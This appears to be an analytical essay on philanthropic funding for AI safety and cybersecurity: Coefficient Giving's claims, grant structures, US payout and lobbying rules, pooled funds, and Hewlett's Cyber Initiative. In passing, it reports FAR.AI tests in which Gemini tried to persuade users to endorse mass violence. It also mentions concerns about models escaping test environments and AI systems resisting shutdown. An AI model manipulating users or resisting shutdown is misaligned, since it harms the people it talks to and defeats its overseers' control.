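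Coefficient Giving defends funding so much uncertain work with an approach it calls hits-based giving. It expects some grants to achieve nothing and a few to do most of the good, so a low success rate need not mean a bad portfolio. The early grant to MATS fits that pattern. But a portfolio with no hits looks the same for years as one whose hits are still to come, and when the work is meant to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen, funders could wait indefinitely to learn which one they have.

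### The case for more funders

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving asked other donors to join it in funding AI safety and security. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) states that Coefficient's staff could usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant.

The marginal grant is the least valuable one that Good Ventures considers worth making, so it is easier to beat than the average grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Good Ventures funds everything within its scope that does at least 10 units of good per $1,000. It passes over a conservative policy group that would do 30, because the two are a poor fit. A new donor who funds that group does three times as much good per dollar as the marginal grant, without better judgement than Good Ventures.

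Coefficient gives conservative groups as an example of what Good Ventures may not fund. It says that policy groups gain credibility from donors who share their politics or come from their part of the world, and that many grantees want to limit how much they take from one source. It also thinks that a field with one dominant funder repeats that funder's mistakes, and admits that it was slow to expand technical safety research. Finally, it says that AI safety as a whole has too little money for the size of the risk.

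The points about fit and credibility support the multiple best because they explain why good projects go without Good Ventures' money. The general shortage of money does not support it, because a shortage across the field also makes Good Ventures' marginal grant more valuable, leaving the ratio unchanged.

The range is a staff estimate, and the article gives no calculation behind it. Coefficient was also recruiting donors able to give at least $250,000 a year at the time. Even a factor of five is less than a point and a half on 80,000 Hours' scale, well within what that organisation calls a close call between causes. Comparing two AI grants is easier than comparing an AI grant with a malaria grant, so the claim may still be right, but donors have to take it largely on trust.

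The advantage should also shrink as other donors arrive, but it had not disappeared by May 2026. That month, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance work, told a reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that other donors' money was still scarcer than Coefficient's.

### How much money the field receives

Coefficient Giving compared AI with climate change to show the shortage of AI funding. Philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimated was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio implies an AI total of about $450–750 million.

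Newer figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, an online platform where donors fund AI safety projects. The amounts for the thirteen funders in its main table add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's giving rises from $409 million to $1 billion, but its share of the total falls from 72% to 54%. Both totals count some money twice, because some funders give to others on the list. The 2026 total is also partly guesswork. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which said in June that it was finalising AI grants but had not published a list of them by 1 November. The table doesn't separate AI security from the rest, so readers can't tell from it how much goes to protecting model weights or power grids.

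If climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level, it is now five to eight times as large as AI giving, instead of twenty times. 80,000 Hours thinks returns probably diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of spending solves about as much as the last. If so, when spending rises from $566 million to $1.85 billion, an extra dollar does about 30% as much good as it did the year before, unless the problem has grown or become easier to solve.

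Coefficient's staff now expect AI with very large effects on the world to arrive sooner, and they say better models have made safety research more productive. Those changes would have to be worth a factor of about three between 2025 and 2026 for the marginal dollar to do as much good as before. They may have been that large, but nobody has measured them, so this is a judgement about scale and tractability.

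Comparing only charitable giving is also an odd way to measure neglect, because it mainly shows what donors prefer. Coefficient's own definition of neglect includes the attention a problem gets from businesses and governments. Both spend heavily on climate, and AI companies and governments pay for some safety and security work.

An earlier appeal for cybersecurity had the same weakness. In April 2021 Hewlett, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Gula Tech Foundation led an open letter asking donors to give more to the field. The Gulas made their money in cybersecurity. Thirty organisations and individuals signed the letter, and CyberScoop noted that some of them stood to benefit directly.

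Cybersecurity received a fraction of 1% of philanthropic funding for peace and security over nearly a decade, according to CyberScoop's *A push for cybersecurity philanthropic giving launches* (2021). The share was rising, and in 2018 it was 4.03%, or $15.2 million out of $376.8 million, according to SC Media's *Cyber nonprofits ask billionaire philanthropists to show them some love*. Cybersecurity's share of all philanthropy was far smaller, since these figures cover only peace and security grants. Hewlett's new programme will average more per year than the 2018 cybersecurity total, although it also covers biotechnology and quantum computing.

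Companies and governments already spent billions on cybersecurity in 2021, so the subject as a whole was hardly neglected. The signatories had a stronger case when they asked donors to support a new field of "theorists and practitioners", which few others were funding. Whether a subject counts as neglected depends on how narrowly one defines it, as with Hewlett's own test, and 80,000 Hours warns against comparing a broad problem with a narrow one.

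Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to TNW. Most of that would go to causes other than AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 forecasting model, estimates that giving to AI safety, strictly defined, will be $6.84 billion a year, but nearly all of that estimate depends on the same two companies and on guesses about how much their shareholders will give and to which causes. TNW points out that a fall in AI share prices would reduce funding for scrutinising AI companies just when people had more reason to doubt them.

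Coefficient Giving argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the expected increase in funding is a reason to give to AI safety now. In its view, money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan, and grantees that expand now will be able to use the later money well. Another donor who expects the same increase could conclude that AI safety won't stay neglected and that another cause needs the money more.

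### From open calls to finding gaps

Coefficient closed its open call on AI governance on 25 January 2026. Under the call, anyone could submit a short expression of interest, and first grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year. Coefficient said it wanted staff to spend more time identifying and filling important gaps themselves.

Muehlhauser explained more fully in his May post that Coefficient had not received good applications for many of the projects it considered most urgent, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, specialised outside auditors, and technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement on AI. To fill such a gap, staff have to work out what is missing, persuade a suitable founder to take it on and help the new organisation start. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Muehlhauser wanted to do both but didn't have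 enough people, and he estimated that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year.

A reader who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, was not convinced. That fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The reader asked why, if that works, Coefficient couldn't do the same. Muehlhauser answered that some of those organisations were deliberately looking for other donors, some were waiting in Coefficient's queue, and some could use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard for funding. He also said that most of the new staff time on his team would go into strategy and finding founders, which temporary evaluators don't do. His answer explains why Coefficient needs experienced staff for new organisations,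 but it explains the queue less well, because temporary evaluators could presumably shorten it.

The change also moves Coefficient away from the formula. For years it tried to equalise marginal returns across its funds by shifting money to wherever an extra dollar would do more good. In his 2026 letter, Berger wrote that many of Coefficient's best grants had been far above its bar, but had not been available until staff recruited a founder or built an organisation. Comparing marginal returns can't rank a project that nobody has started. Berger also worried that funders who take responsibility for solving a problem may treat grantees like subcontractors, whereas a marginal funder will back any good proposal, including one based on a strategy it would never have thought of.

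Funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Speed makes sense if the danger is close, but it leaves less time to notice that an estimate is wrong.

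Outsiders can still apply in some cases. In September Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, which lists the ones it wants. A think tank with an idea that isn't on any funder's list was probably better off under the old call.

### Panels, advisers and technical calls

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on a panel of part-time evaluators to recommend who should get its money. In 2026 there were twelve evaluators in three groups, which SFF calls tracks. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, has funded SFF since 2019. AI received 86% of SFF's $34 million in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

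A panel brings in more opinions than a single programme officer, but its results are hard to predict. Manifund reports that SFF had expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million, but recommendations from the panel process totalled $63.13 million. The Freedom Track was the largest of the three tracks, at $31.22 million, though SFF had expected $2–4 million. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that there had been confusion and delays, and that some recommended applications never went forward. A new panel of outside organisations comments on disputed grants but cannot block them.

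Moskovitz paid for $29.03 million of the round, so an applicant who gets money from both SFF and Coefficient may have satisfied two sets of judges but still depend partly on his money. SFF also offers a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, which is closer to AI security than most of its grants. The inspectors would look for risks such as leaks from a laboratory or a model getting out of its test environment.

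Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, works on a much smaller scale and starts from its own research. Its *Building global resilience to AI risks* divides protection into preventing the release of a dangerous AI system, stopping a local disaster from spreading, and surviving one that does spread. It argues that donors concentrate on prevention and neglect resilience, which is probably more tractable because it can build on ordinary crisis management. For these reasons, Founders Pledge gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security to study how the US government could detect and contain AI incidents. The claim that resilience is neglected is easier to accept than the claim that it is more tractable, because some of the measures listed, such as reliably shutting down an AI system that resists, could be as hard as prevention.

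Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five more grants, totaling over $1 million, each meant to fill a specific gap. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people, which the EU's AI Office needed before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. FAR.AI's earlier tests had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI told Google, Google reduced Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is unusually direct evidence that such testing can change a product, and the project was small enough for a modest funder to support.

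Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors and finds most opportunities through its own research, so donors don't have to hire someone to judge proposals. It wants clients who give at least $1 million a year, though its private funds accept donors from $100,000. According to Manifund, Longview directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient refers donors to Longview's funds, so people who take advice from both may hear about many of the same organisations.

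The Foresight Institute, which supports research on emerging technologies, chose a technical subject and invited proposals. Its *Request for Proposals* sought AI tools that find security flaws, systems with mathematically provable security, and computing that no single organisation controls. It offered $4.5–5.5 million a year in grants, which typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000. Technical advisers reviewed the stronger applications every quarter. Applicants did not need an introduction or have to show that their problem was more important than others, such as malaria.

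That call listed nuclear and energy systems among the infrastructure Foresight hoped to protect, so it was closer to the security of physical systems than most of the AI grants described here. In 2025 Foresight announced that it was shifting the programme's focus. Its next call covered local computing, coordination and AI-led science, usually with grants of $30,000 to $100,000, and closed on 31 October 2026.

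## How grants are structured

After choosing a recipient, a foundation must decide how much control to keep over the money. It can give a think tank $300,000 to spend as it likes, or $300,000 to study the passwords on water system controllers. The choice will probably affect whom the think tank hires. The foundation may also look for other donors to share the cost, or set a date after which it will stop giving.

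### General support and project grants

General support is money that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. It suits organisations that mainly provide a service that has to run every day. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, scans the internet for exposed and infected machines and sends free daily reports to more than 9,000 network owners and to national response teams covering 175 countries. In late 2025 the Common Good Cyber Fund gave it $400,000 for its core operations, according to the Internet Society, the nonprofit that runs the fund.

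It is hard to tell what general support has achieved. The Internet Security Research Group received $300,000 in the same round. It runs Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections, and it expected to be securing at least a billion websites by the end of 2026. The grant comes to 0.03 cents per site, but that figure doesn't measure its effect, because Let's Encrypt was running long before the grant and most of those sites would have had certificates anyway. The grant probably mattered more for the routine work it paid for, such as fundraising and restructuring a database. General support can also keep a mediocre organisation going for years, because the organisation never has to deliver a particular result by a particular date.

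A project grant pays for an agreed piece of work and suits research with a clear end point. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies set up in 2023, gave one to the company Nemesys Insights for a benchmark and "human uplift" study on industrial control systems, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. At the end of the grant, the funder can check whether the study was completed and how good it is.

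Project grants often pay too little towards rent, accounts and management. If a study needs $200,000 for salaries and $50,000 for these shared costs, but the funder allows only $20,000 for the shared costs, the organisation has to find $30,000 elsewhere. Each further grant on these terms adds to the shortfall, so five would leave it $150,000 short. A project grant's fixed plan can also go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's simulated network and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so a researcher who had promised to test only the older model would have reached the wrong conclusion about what AI can do.

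Restricting a grant to one project sometimes has less effect than the funder expects. If a think tank already planned to spend $300,000 of its own money on a password study, a project grant for that study frees that money for other work. The foundation gets the report it asked for, but its grant in effect pays for the other work.

Many grants fall between the two forms. The Internet Society describes $300,000 for the CyberPeace Institute, which helps civil society groups with security, as general operating support, but it also expected the institute to reach at least 150 at-risk groups and hold 15 workshops by the end of 2026. The fund's later grants follow what the Internet Society Foundation's *Common Good Cyber Fund Grant Program Information Session* (2026) calls a "hybrid unrestricted model". Applicants describe their organisation's needs and submit its whole budget, but reviewers also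 consider whether applicants can deliver the projects they propose. These projects give the funder something to measure. A recipient that wants its grant renewed may still treat the targets as binding, even if the grant agreement allows it more freedom.

### US rules on payout and lobbying

Tax law affects how foundations structure their grants. Section 4942 of the US Internal Revenue Code requires a private foundation that mainly gives grants to pay out about 5% of the average value of its investments each year. The foundation has until the end of the following year to do this, and owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. Grants and the reasonable costs of running grant programmes count towards the minimum, but fees to investment managers don't.

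Hewlett has about $14 billion in assets, so the law requires it to spend at least roughly $700 million a year. The law has almost no influence on which subjects a foundation funds. If Hewlett stopped funding security work, it would have to spend the same money on other charitable work.

The payout rule generally counts payments when the foundation makes them, so only the part of a five-year award paid this year counts toward this year's total. Public charities, which draw their support from many sources, include most universities and think tanks. A payment to a public charity that the foundation does not control usually counts at once, even if the charity holds the money for a year before passing it on. A pooled fund run by a public charity is therefore convenient for a foundation that is behind on its payout, though the eventual grantees may wait some time for the money.

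The lobbying rules have more effect on the form of a grant. Section 4945 of the code puts a 20% tax on money that a private foundation spends on lobbying, and the tax can rise to 100% if the foundation doesn't correct the mistake, so in practice it works as a ban. Lobbying is defined fairly narrowly as pressing legislators to take a side on specific legislation, or urging the public to press them. Asking the EPA to rewrite a security rule for water utilities does not count, because the EPA is not a legislature. A think tank can also publish a full and fair study of a bill that reaches a conclusion about it, provided the study doesn't directly tell readers to contact their representatives.

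Public charities, unlike private foundations, may do some lobbying. Most can choose a formula under which a charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable work may spend up to $250,000 of that on lobbying. Treasury regulations let a private foundation give such a charity general support without paying the tax on lobbying expenditures, even if the charity then lobbies, as long as the foundation hasn't earmarked the money for lobbying. An oral understanding counts as earmarking, even if the written agreement says "general support".

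A private foundation has to be more careful with a project grant than with general support. If a think tank plans a $300,000 project on water security and budgets $60,000 of it for lobbying Congress, the foundation can safely give up to $240,000, the part not budgeted for lobbying, and somebody else has to pay for the rest. With general support, the foundation doesn't need to make this calculation. A foundation that wants better laws therefore has a legal reason to prefer general support, but the charity may spend none of the money on those laws.

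When the recipient is a company, however, the rules favor project grants. A private foundation that funds a business such as Nemesys must investigate it beforehand, restrict the money to agreed charitable purposes in writing, and collect reports on how the company spent it. Lawyers call these requirements expenditure responsibility. A small foundation may decide the paperwork isn't worth the effort.

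### Open calls and invited proposals

An open call lets a funder consider applicants it doesn't already know. The Common Good Cyber Fund's 2026 call ran from 23 June to 4 August and offered two-year grants of $100,000 to $300,000. Applications could be in English, French or Spanish, and the Internet Society Foundation gave priority to groups based or working in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

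The call also asked for audited accounts and tax filings for the last two years. These help the foundation judge whether an organisation can manage $300,000, but many small groups have never paid for an audit, so the requirement puts some of the intended applicants at a disadvantage. Larger grantees can partly make up for this by passing money on. Access Now, which runs a digital security helpline for activists and journalists, won $300,000 and will direct some of it to local help desks, according to *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees* (Afonso, 2026).

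Open calls also take a lot of applicants' time. The AI Safety Fund received over 100 proposals for eleven grants worth a little over $5 million in total. If each proposal took two weeks to write, which is a guess, the applicants spent about four working years on them. At $200,000 a year for a researcher, that time was worth $800,000, or about a sixth of the money awarded, and most of it went into unsuccessful proposals. A short first-stage application, like the expression of interest Coefficient Giving used for its AI governance call, reduces this waste.

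With invited proposals, the funder chooses which organizations can apply. The Common Good Cyber Fund started this way, with a pilot round from September to December 2025. The fund was still finishing its governance and its evaluation framework, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Internet Society Common Good Cyber Fund Strategy* (2026). Inviting proposals allowed it to grant $1.9 million to six established nonprofits before that work was done, with light applications and reporting.

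The invitation list drew on mapping and recommendations from Common Good Cyber, an alliance of cybersecurity nonprofits. Pilot grants went to four organizations that the GFCE, an international forum on cyber expertise, lists as members of the alliance's secretariat: Shadowserver, the CyberPeace Institute, the Global Cyber Alliance, and FIRST, an association of incident response teams. Together they got $1.2 million, or 63% of the money. They run widely used services, and an independent panel might well have picked them too, but the fund can't show that because nobody outside the list could compete.

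### Matching and limits on one funder's share

A recipient may refuse to take more than a certain share of its budget from one funder, so that no single funder can shut it down or dictate its views. This limit works like a matching requirement, even if nobody intended it to, because a funder that has reached it can give more only if the recipient also raises more from other sources.

If one funder may provide at most a share *s* of a budget *B*, it can give up to *sB*, and other donors must provide at least (1 − *s*)*B*. The funder can therefore give up to *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars for each dollar from other donors. The table assumes that other donors give $600,000 and that the funder gives the maximum allowed.

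| Largest share from one funder | Added per outside dollar | Large funder's grant | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | $1.00 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Two fifths | $0.67 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| One third | $0.50 | $300,000 | $900,000 |

Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding from a single source such as Good Ventures, and that a dollar from another funder can therefore unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. This ratio is right if the limit is just under half of a grantee's funding. If the limit is one third, each dollar from another funder unlocks only 50 cents. If the one-third limit applies to every funder, the two thirds that Good Ventures doesn't provide must also come from at least two donors.

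The match works only if the limit is what keeps the large funder from giving more. If Good Ventures provides a fifth of an organisation's budget and doesn't want to give more, another outside dollar won't increase its grant. The match also applies to losses. If an organisation at a limit of one half loses $600,000 from outside donors, it has to give up $600,000 from its main funder as well.

The value of a match also depends on what Good Ventures would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the organisation does 20 units of good per $1,000 and Good Ventures' marginal grant does 10. A donor's $1,000 does 20 units of good. Good Ventures then matches it by moving $1,000 from its marginal grant to the organisation, which gains 20 units and loses 10. The donor has therefore caused 30 units of good. Counting the matched money without subtracting the loss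 would give 40. If the organisation were no better than the marginal grant, the match would add nothing.

Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors. A match raises extra money if it persuades people to give who otherwise wouldn't. But if the large funder would have paid in full anyway, the match is mostly a fundraising device, and new donors should not count the matching money as a result of their gift.

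### The Common Good Cyber Fund

The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Shifting Power* defines a pooled fund as one in which several funders contribute money and give a separate body the power to make grants. A donor without specialist staff can rely on the fund's staff, and a small nonprofit can write one application instead of several, but each donor gives up the final decision on grants.

The donors to the Common Good Cyber Fund are the governments of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, together with Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Internet Society. The Internet Society Foundation reviews applications and makes recommendations to the Internet Society, which makes the final choice. A committee of technical experts, policy experts and donor representatives advises on strategy. A security group helping dissidents therefore doesn't have to take money directly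 from a foreign ministry, although the ministries appear on the fund's public list of donors.

The Global Cyber Alliance chairs the advisory committee, and part of its $300,000 pilot grant paid for that work. The work is necessary, and the committee doesn't choose grantees, but an organisation that both advises a fund on its priorities and receives its grants has a conflict of interest. A chair that was ineligible for grants would avoid this conflict.

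On 2 December 2026 the fund awarded $3.85 million in two-year grants to 14 nonprofits. The grants average $275,000, or $137,500 a year, which is less than the $200,000 a year that one researcher might cost with overheads. Five grants support shared security infrastructure, seven pay for practical help to people under threat, and two go to coordination and standards. "Infrastructure" here means systems such as internet routing and the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Keeping these working helps hospitals and utilities along with everyone else, but the fund doesn't pay to secure physical equipment such as a utility's pumps.

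The fund's long-term aim is a budget of $50 million a year, according to Help Net Security's *Common Good Cyber Fund launches to support nonprofits protecting the internet*. An annual round the size of the latest one would be less than 8% of that. The fund has a better chance of growing than most charities because several governments donate to it, but a budget cut by one government could also reduce every recipient's grants.

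### The AI Safety Fund after the Meridian Institute

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with over $10 million. Its contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropies (Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation) also contributed. The fund was meant to support independent tests of what the four companies' models can do, so it needed a manager from outside those companies, and the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, took that role.

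Meridian invited the AI Safety Fund's first grantees and planned open calls for later rounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models. Outsiders can get access to these more easily, but some of the most worrying behaviour may appear while a company is still testing a model before release.

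The open calls came out in late 2024. In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund itself. That December the Forum announced the eleven grantees, including Nemesys. Judging by their titles, three of the projects concern cyber attack or defence. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks, but doesn't say how much is left.

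The grant money remained available after Meridian, its manager, closed, which is some credit to the arrangement. But the funding is less independent now that the Forum manages it, because the Forum's founding members include Google and OpenAI. The Forum says the eleven projects went through a rigorous review, but it doesn't name the reviewers or say how many of the decisions Meridian had made before it closed. There is no sign that the Forum has suppressed a result, but a researcher who hopes for another grant might still be cautious about reporting something embarrassing about a Google or OpenAI model.

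The philanthropic donors could have acted as a counterweight, but one of them, Tallinn, also has a large stake in the industry. He led an early investment round in Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders, according to *Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). Donors who want a pool to remain independent could agree at the start on who will take over if the manager closes, and rule out anyone whose products the grantees will test.

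### Humanity AI and its $500 million

Ten US foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years to give the public more say over AI. Members make "aligned grants" from their own budgets, with input from the group, according to Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. Each member must make these grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. Most of the money appears to be given this way, but Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that manages money for other donors, also runs a separate pooled fund.

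The launch announcement, MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, does not state the size of the pool. In May 2026 Humanity AI awarded $8 million from the pool and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Ford Foundation. Together these amount to 3.6% of the $500 million. Packard is paying $2.3 million over 60 months to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors for Humanity AI, according to the Packard Foundation's *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors* grants list. If all ten founders paid the same amount, the total would be $23 million, or 4.6%. Others may be paying much more, and the pool could grow before 2030, but so far it is a small part of the initiative.

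Members could have made many aligned grants without Humanity AI. MacArthur announced $10 million in aligned grants, including money for the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center, all of which the pool has also funded. MacArthur describes the $500 million as new investment, but outsiders can't easily check how much of it the ten foundations would have spent on AI anyway, so the figure is a poor measure of what the collaboration has added.

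Humanity AI also takes a broad view of security. Its examples at launch were driverless cars and automated credit decisions, where it aims to hold AI makers to high standards. The clearest security grant so far is MacArthur's $2 million to AI Now for work on national security and AI, listed in the foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. MacArthur also gave New America, a think tank, $1 million for international discussions and other work on AI and geopolitics. The Council on Foreign Relations received $500,000 from the pool for policy analysis, and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice received the same amount from it for work on accountability for digital and AI harms.

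None of these grants is for protecting model weights, power grids or water systems. The pool's $10 million open call won't fund this work either, because it accepts only proposals on education, work and culture, according to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026). It also excludes projects that consist only of research. Humanity AI may do a good deal for teachers and artists, but very little of the $500 million should count as funding for AI security.

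Coefficient Giving mostly avoids pooled funds in AI policy and advises donors separately, because policy groups gain credibility from donors who share their politics or region. Pooled funds make more sense for work like Shadowserver's, since a network owner warned about an infected machine is unlikely to care who paid for the warning.

### Programmes with an end date

The Hewlett Foundation has limited its security programme to five years. A time limit lets a board enter a subject without promising to support it for ever. It can also make staff concentrate on what they can finish. It suits work that organisations can complete and then no longer need a grant for, such as replacing encryption that a quantum computer could break.

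Scanning the internet for infected machines is permanent work, but grants fund it only for a fixed period. A nonprofit that uses money from a five-year programme to hire five engineers has to find their salaries elsewhere in year six, or possibly much sooner if the programme gives two-year grants. The Common Good Cyber Fund will run until at least 2030, but a group that won a grant in December 2026 can count on paying staff only until late 2028. It may have to start looking for its next grant after about a year, when it has few results from the first.

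A funder can soften this by making its last grants larger and longer, or by helping grantees find new donors while it still funds them. It has to start either one well before its funding ends. If a grantee limits Hewlett to half of the grantee's budget, each new dollar from other donors in the early years lets Hewlett give another dollar. Those donors are also the most likely to stay after Hewlett leaves.

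## What Hewlett's ten-year Cyber Initiative funded and achieved

Hewlett's Cyber Initiative ran from 2014 until its planned closure at the end of 2023. It spent $163.6 million, with $157 million going to 344 grants and $6.6 million to 74 contracts for related work. These figures come from the *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), the closing evaluation by Informing Change, a consulting firm that Hewlett hired. Hewlett also paid for an evaluation partway through, another of its university grants, and a series of studies of press coverage. This is a lot of evidence for one grant programme, but most of it comes from people Hewlett was paying.

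### Why Hewlett funded a field instead of a policy

In March 2014 Hewlett's staff asked the board for $4 million a year for five years. They argued that hardly anyone paid for independent work on policy questions, such as who should govern the internet or what information companies and governments should be able to see. They did not think cybersecurity as a whole was short of money. *A Proposed Cyber Initiative* (Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer, 2014) noted that the US Defense Department alone was reportedly spending $23 billion on it between 2014 and 2019.

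Informing Change describes three gaps that Hewlett wanted to close. Governments and companies reacted to each new threat without a long-term plan. Few people understood both the technology and public policy. Those few had no community to work in, and engineers and policy experts sometimes distrusted each other. Officials mostly called the field "cybersecurity", while engineers preferred "computer security" and many companies said "infosec". Garcia and colleagues were surprised by how often these different terms got in the way of a conversation.

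Hewlett chose field-building, which means funding the people, institutions and connections that a subject needs, because its staff thought it was too early to know which policies were right. One person they interviewed compared cybersecurity with nuclear strategy before Thomas Schelling and others had worked out a theory of deterrence. Field-building also has more lasting value than a campaign for one bill, because the people it trains can move to the next problem when the debate changes or the bill fails.

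The drawback of building a field is that it can grow without making anyone safer. Hewlett defined cyber policy broadly enough to include net neutrality, surveillance and privacy, so a grantee could do excellent work that did nothing to keep a hospital's computers running. Physical infrastructure was not a priority either. iSEC Partners, a consultancy that surveyed company practices for the 2014 memo, listed protecting critical infrastructure among the needs it considered less pressing than better sharing of information about attacks. The initiative is therefore a close precedent for Hewlett's new grants to policy institutes, but not for grants to protect infrastructure such as water plants.

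### Where the grant money went

By November 2014 Hewlett had added grants of $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* (Schaffhauser, 2014). This raised the programme's budget from $20 million to $65 million within eight months. According to the news site ClearanceJobs, MIT planned to study how large systems protect themselves and why they sometimes fail, Stanford planned to study trustworthiness and the governance of networks, and Berkeley planned to study the different ways cybersecurity might develop.

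Garcia and colleagues had told the board that the field was so new that Hewlett should experiment with different kinds of grant. But in the first year Hewlett gave equal grants to three famous universities, which did little to test different approaches. The grants were one-time awards, so Hewlett also gave up the chance to renew only the ones that worked.

The table, calculated from Informing Change's totals, shows how much of the money went to a few institutions.

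| Recipients | Number of grants | Total | Share of grant money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Stanford and Berkeley | 3 | $45 million | 29% | $15 million |
| Four minority-serving institutions | 4 | Over $20 million | At least 13% | $5–6 million |
| All other grants | 337 | Under $92 million | At most 59% | Under $273,000 |
| Total | 344 | $157 million | 100% | $456,000 |

A few very large grants raise the average. A typical grantee outside those seven institutions got enough to employ one researcher for about a year. The 344 grants went to just over 100 organisations, so many received more than one.

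Hewlett's board renewed the programme in November 2017, a year early, at $10 million a year until the end of 2023. The foundation admitted that it had tried to do too much. It kept three aims: strong institutions, a supply of people trained in both technology and policy, and better communication with officials and the public.

The change affected think tanks most. Hewlett had been making small grants to many of them, and now it made larger, longer and more flexible grants to fewer. Its "anchor" think tanks included the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the R Street Institute, the CyberPeace Institute and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A much smaller share of the money went to communication, including training for journalists and media coaching for researchers.

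Hewlett made its large grants to minority-serving institutions at the very end of the initiative. In 2020 two consultants, Jodi Nelson and Claire McGuinnes, evaluated the university grants and found that none had gone to a minority-serving institution, according to the Hewlett Foundation. They recommended supporting historically Black colleges directly instead of through mostly white partner universities.

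In March 2023 the Hewlett Foundation announced grants to two historically Black institutions, Florida A&M University and Spelman College, and to Florida International University and Turtle Mountain Community College, a tribal college in North Dakota. Florida A&M planned to create a cyber policy institute and eventually a master's degree, and Spelman planned a minor in cyber policy. Florida International would expand an existing programme. Turtle Mountain, which offered a two-year degree in cybersecurity and data privacy, would develop a four-year degree in cyber law and policy.

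These grants came when only nine months of the initiative remained. Some people told Informing Change that they wished the grants had come sooner, because earlier grantees had received years of introductions, training and advice from Hewlett as well as money. It was too early to judge the new degrees in 2023, so the final evaluation could not assess work that had received more than an eighth of the grant money.

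### What the 2016 evaluation found

In 2016 Hewlett hired another consultancy to examine its attempt to connect experts with each other and with policymakers. Camber Collective's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016) draws on more than 30 confidential interviews, about half of them with grantees. Eli Sugarman, then the programme officer, helped develop the list of interviewees. Half the relevant grants had not yet produced a written report, so Camber relied heavily on opinion.

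The three university grants made up about 70% of the money approved by then, but over half of the interviewees doubted that academics would produce research useful to policymakers, or that it would arrive in time. Every former policymaker Camber interviewed had deep reservations about academic writing on the subject. Only six interviewees came from government policymaking, but many academics agreed with them. One former official described working 20-hour days with no time to read anything except internal papers and classified material. Officials who needed advice called someone they knew.

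Smaller grants seemed to get results faster. Harvard's Berkman Center used roughly $400,000–500,000 to bring together experts from universities, companies, advocacy groups and the intelligence agencies. They met regularly for seven or eight hours at a time and produced *Don't Panic*, a report on encryption that led to press coverage and testimony in Congress. Each of the three founding university grants was at least thirty times as large as Berkman's. Camber rightly warned that short grants are bound to show results sooner than long ones. It questioned whether any institution in such a young field could spend $15 million well, but did not claim that the large grants had failed.

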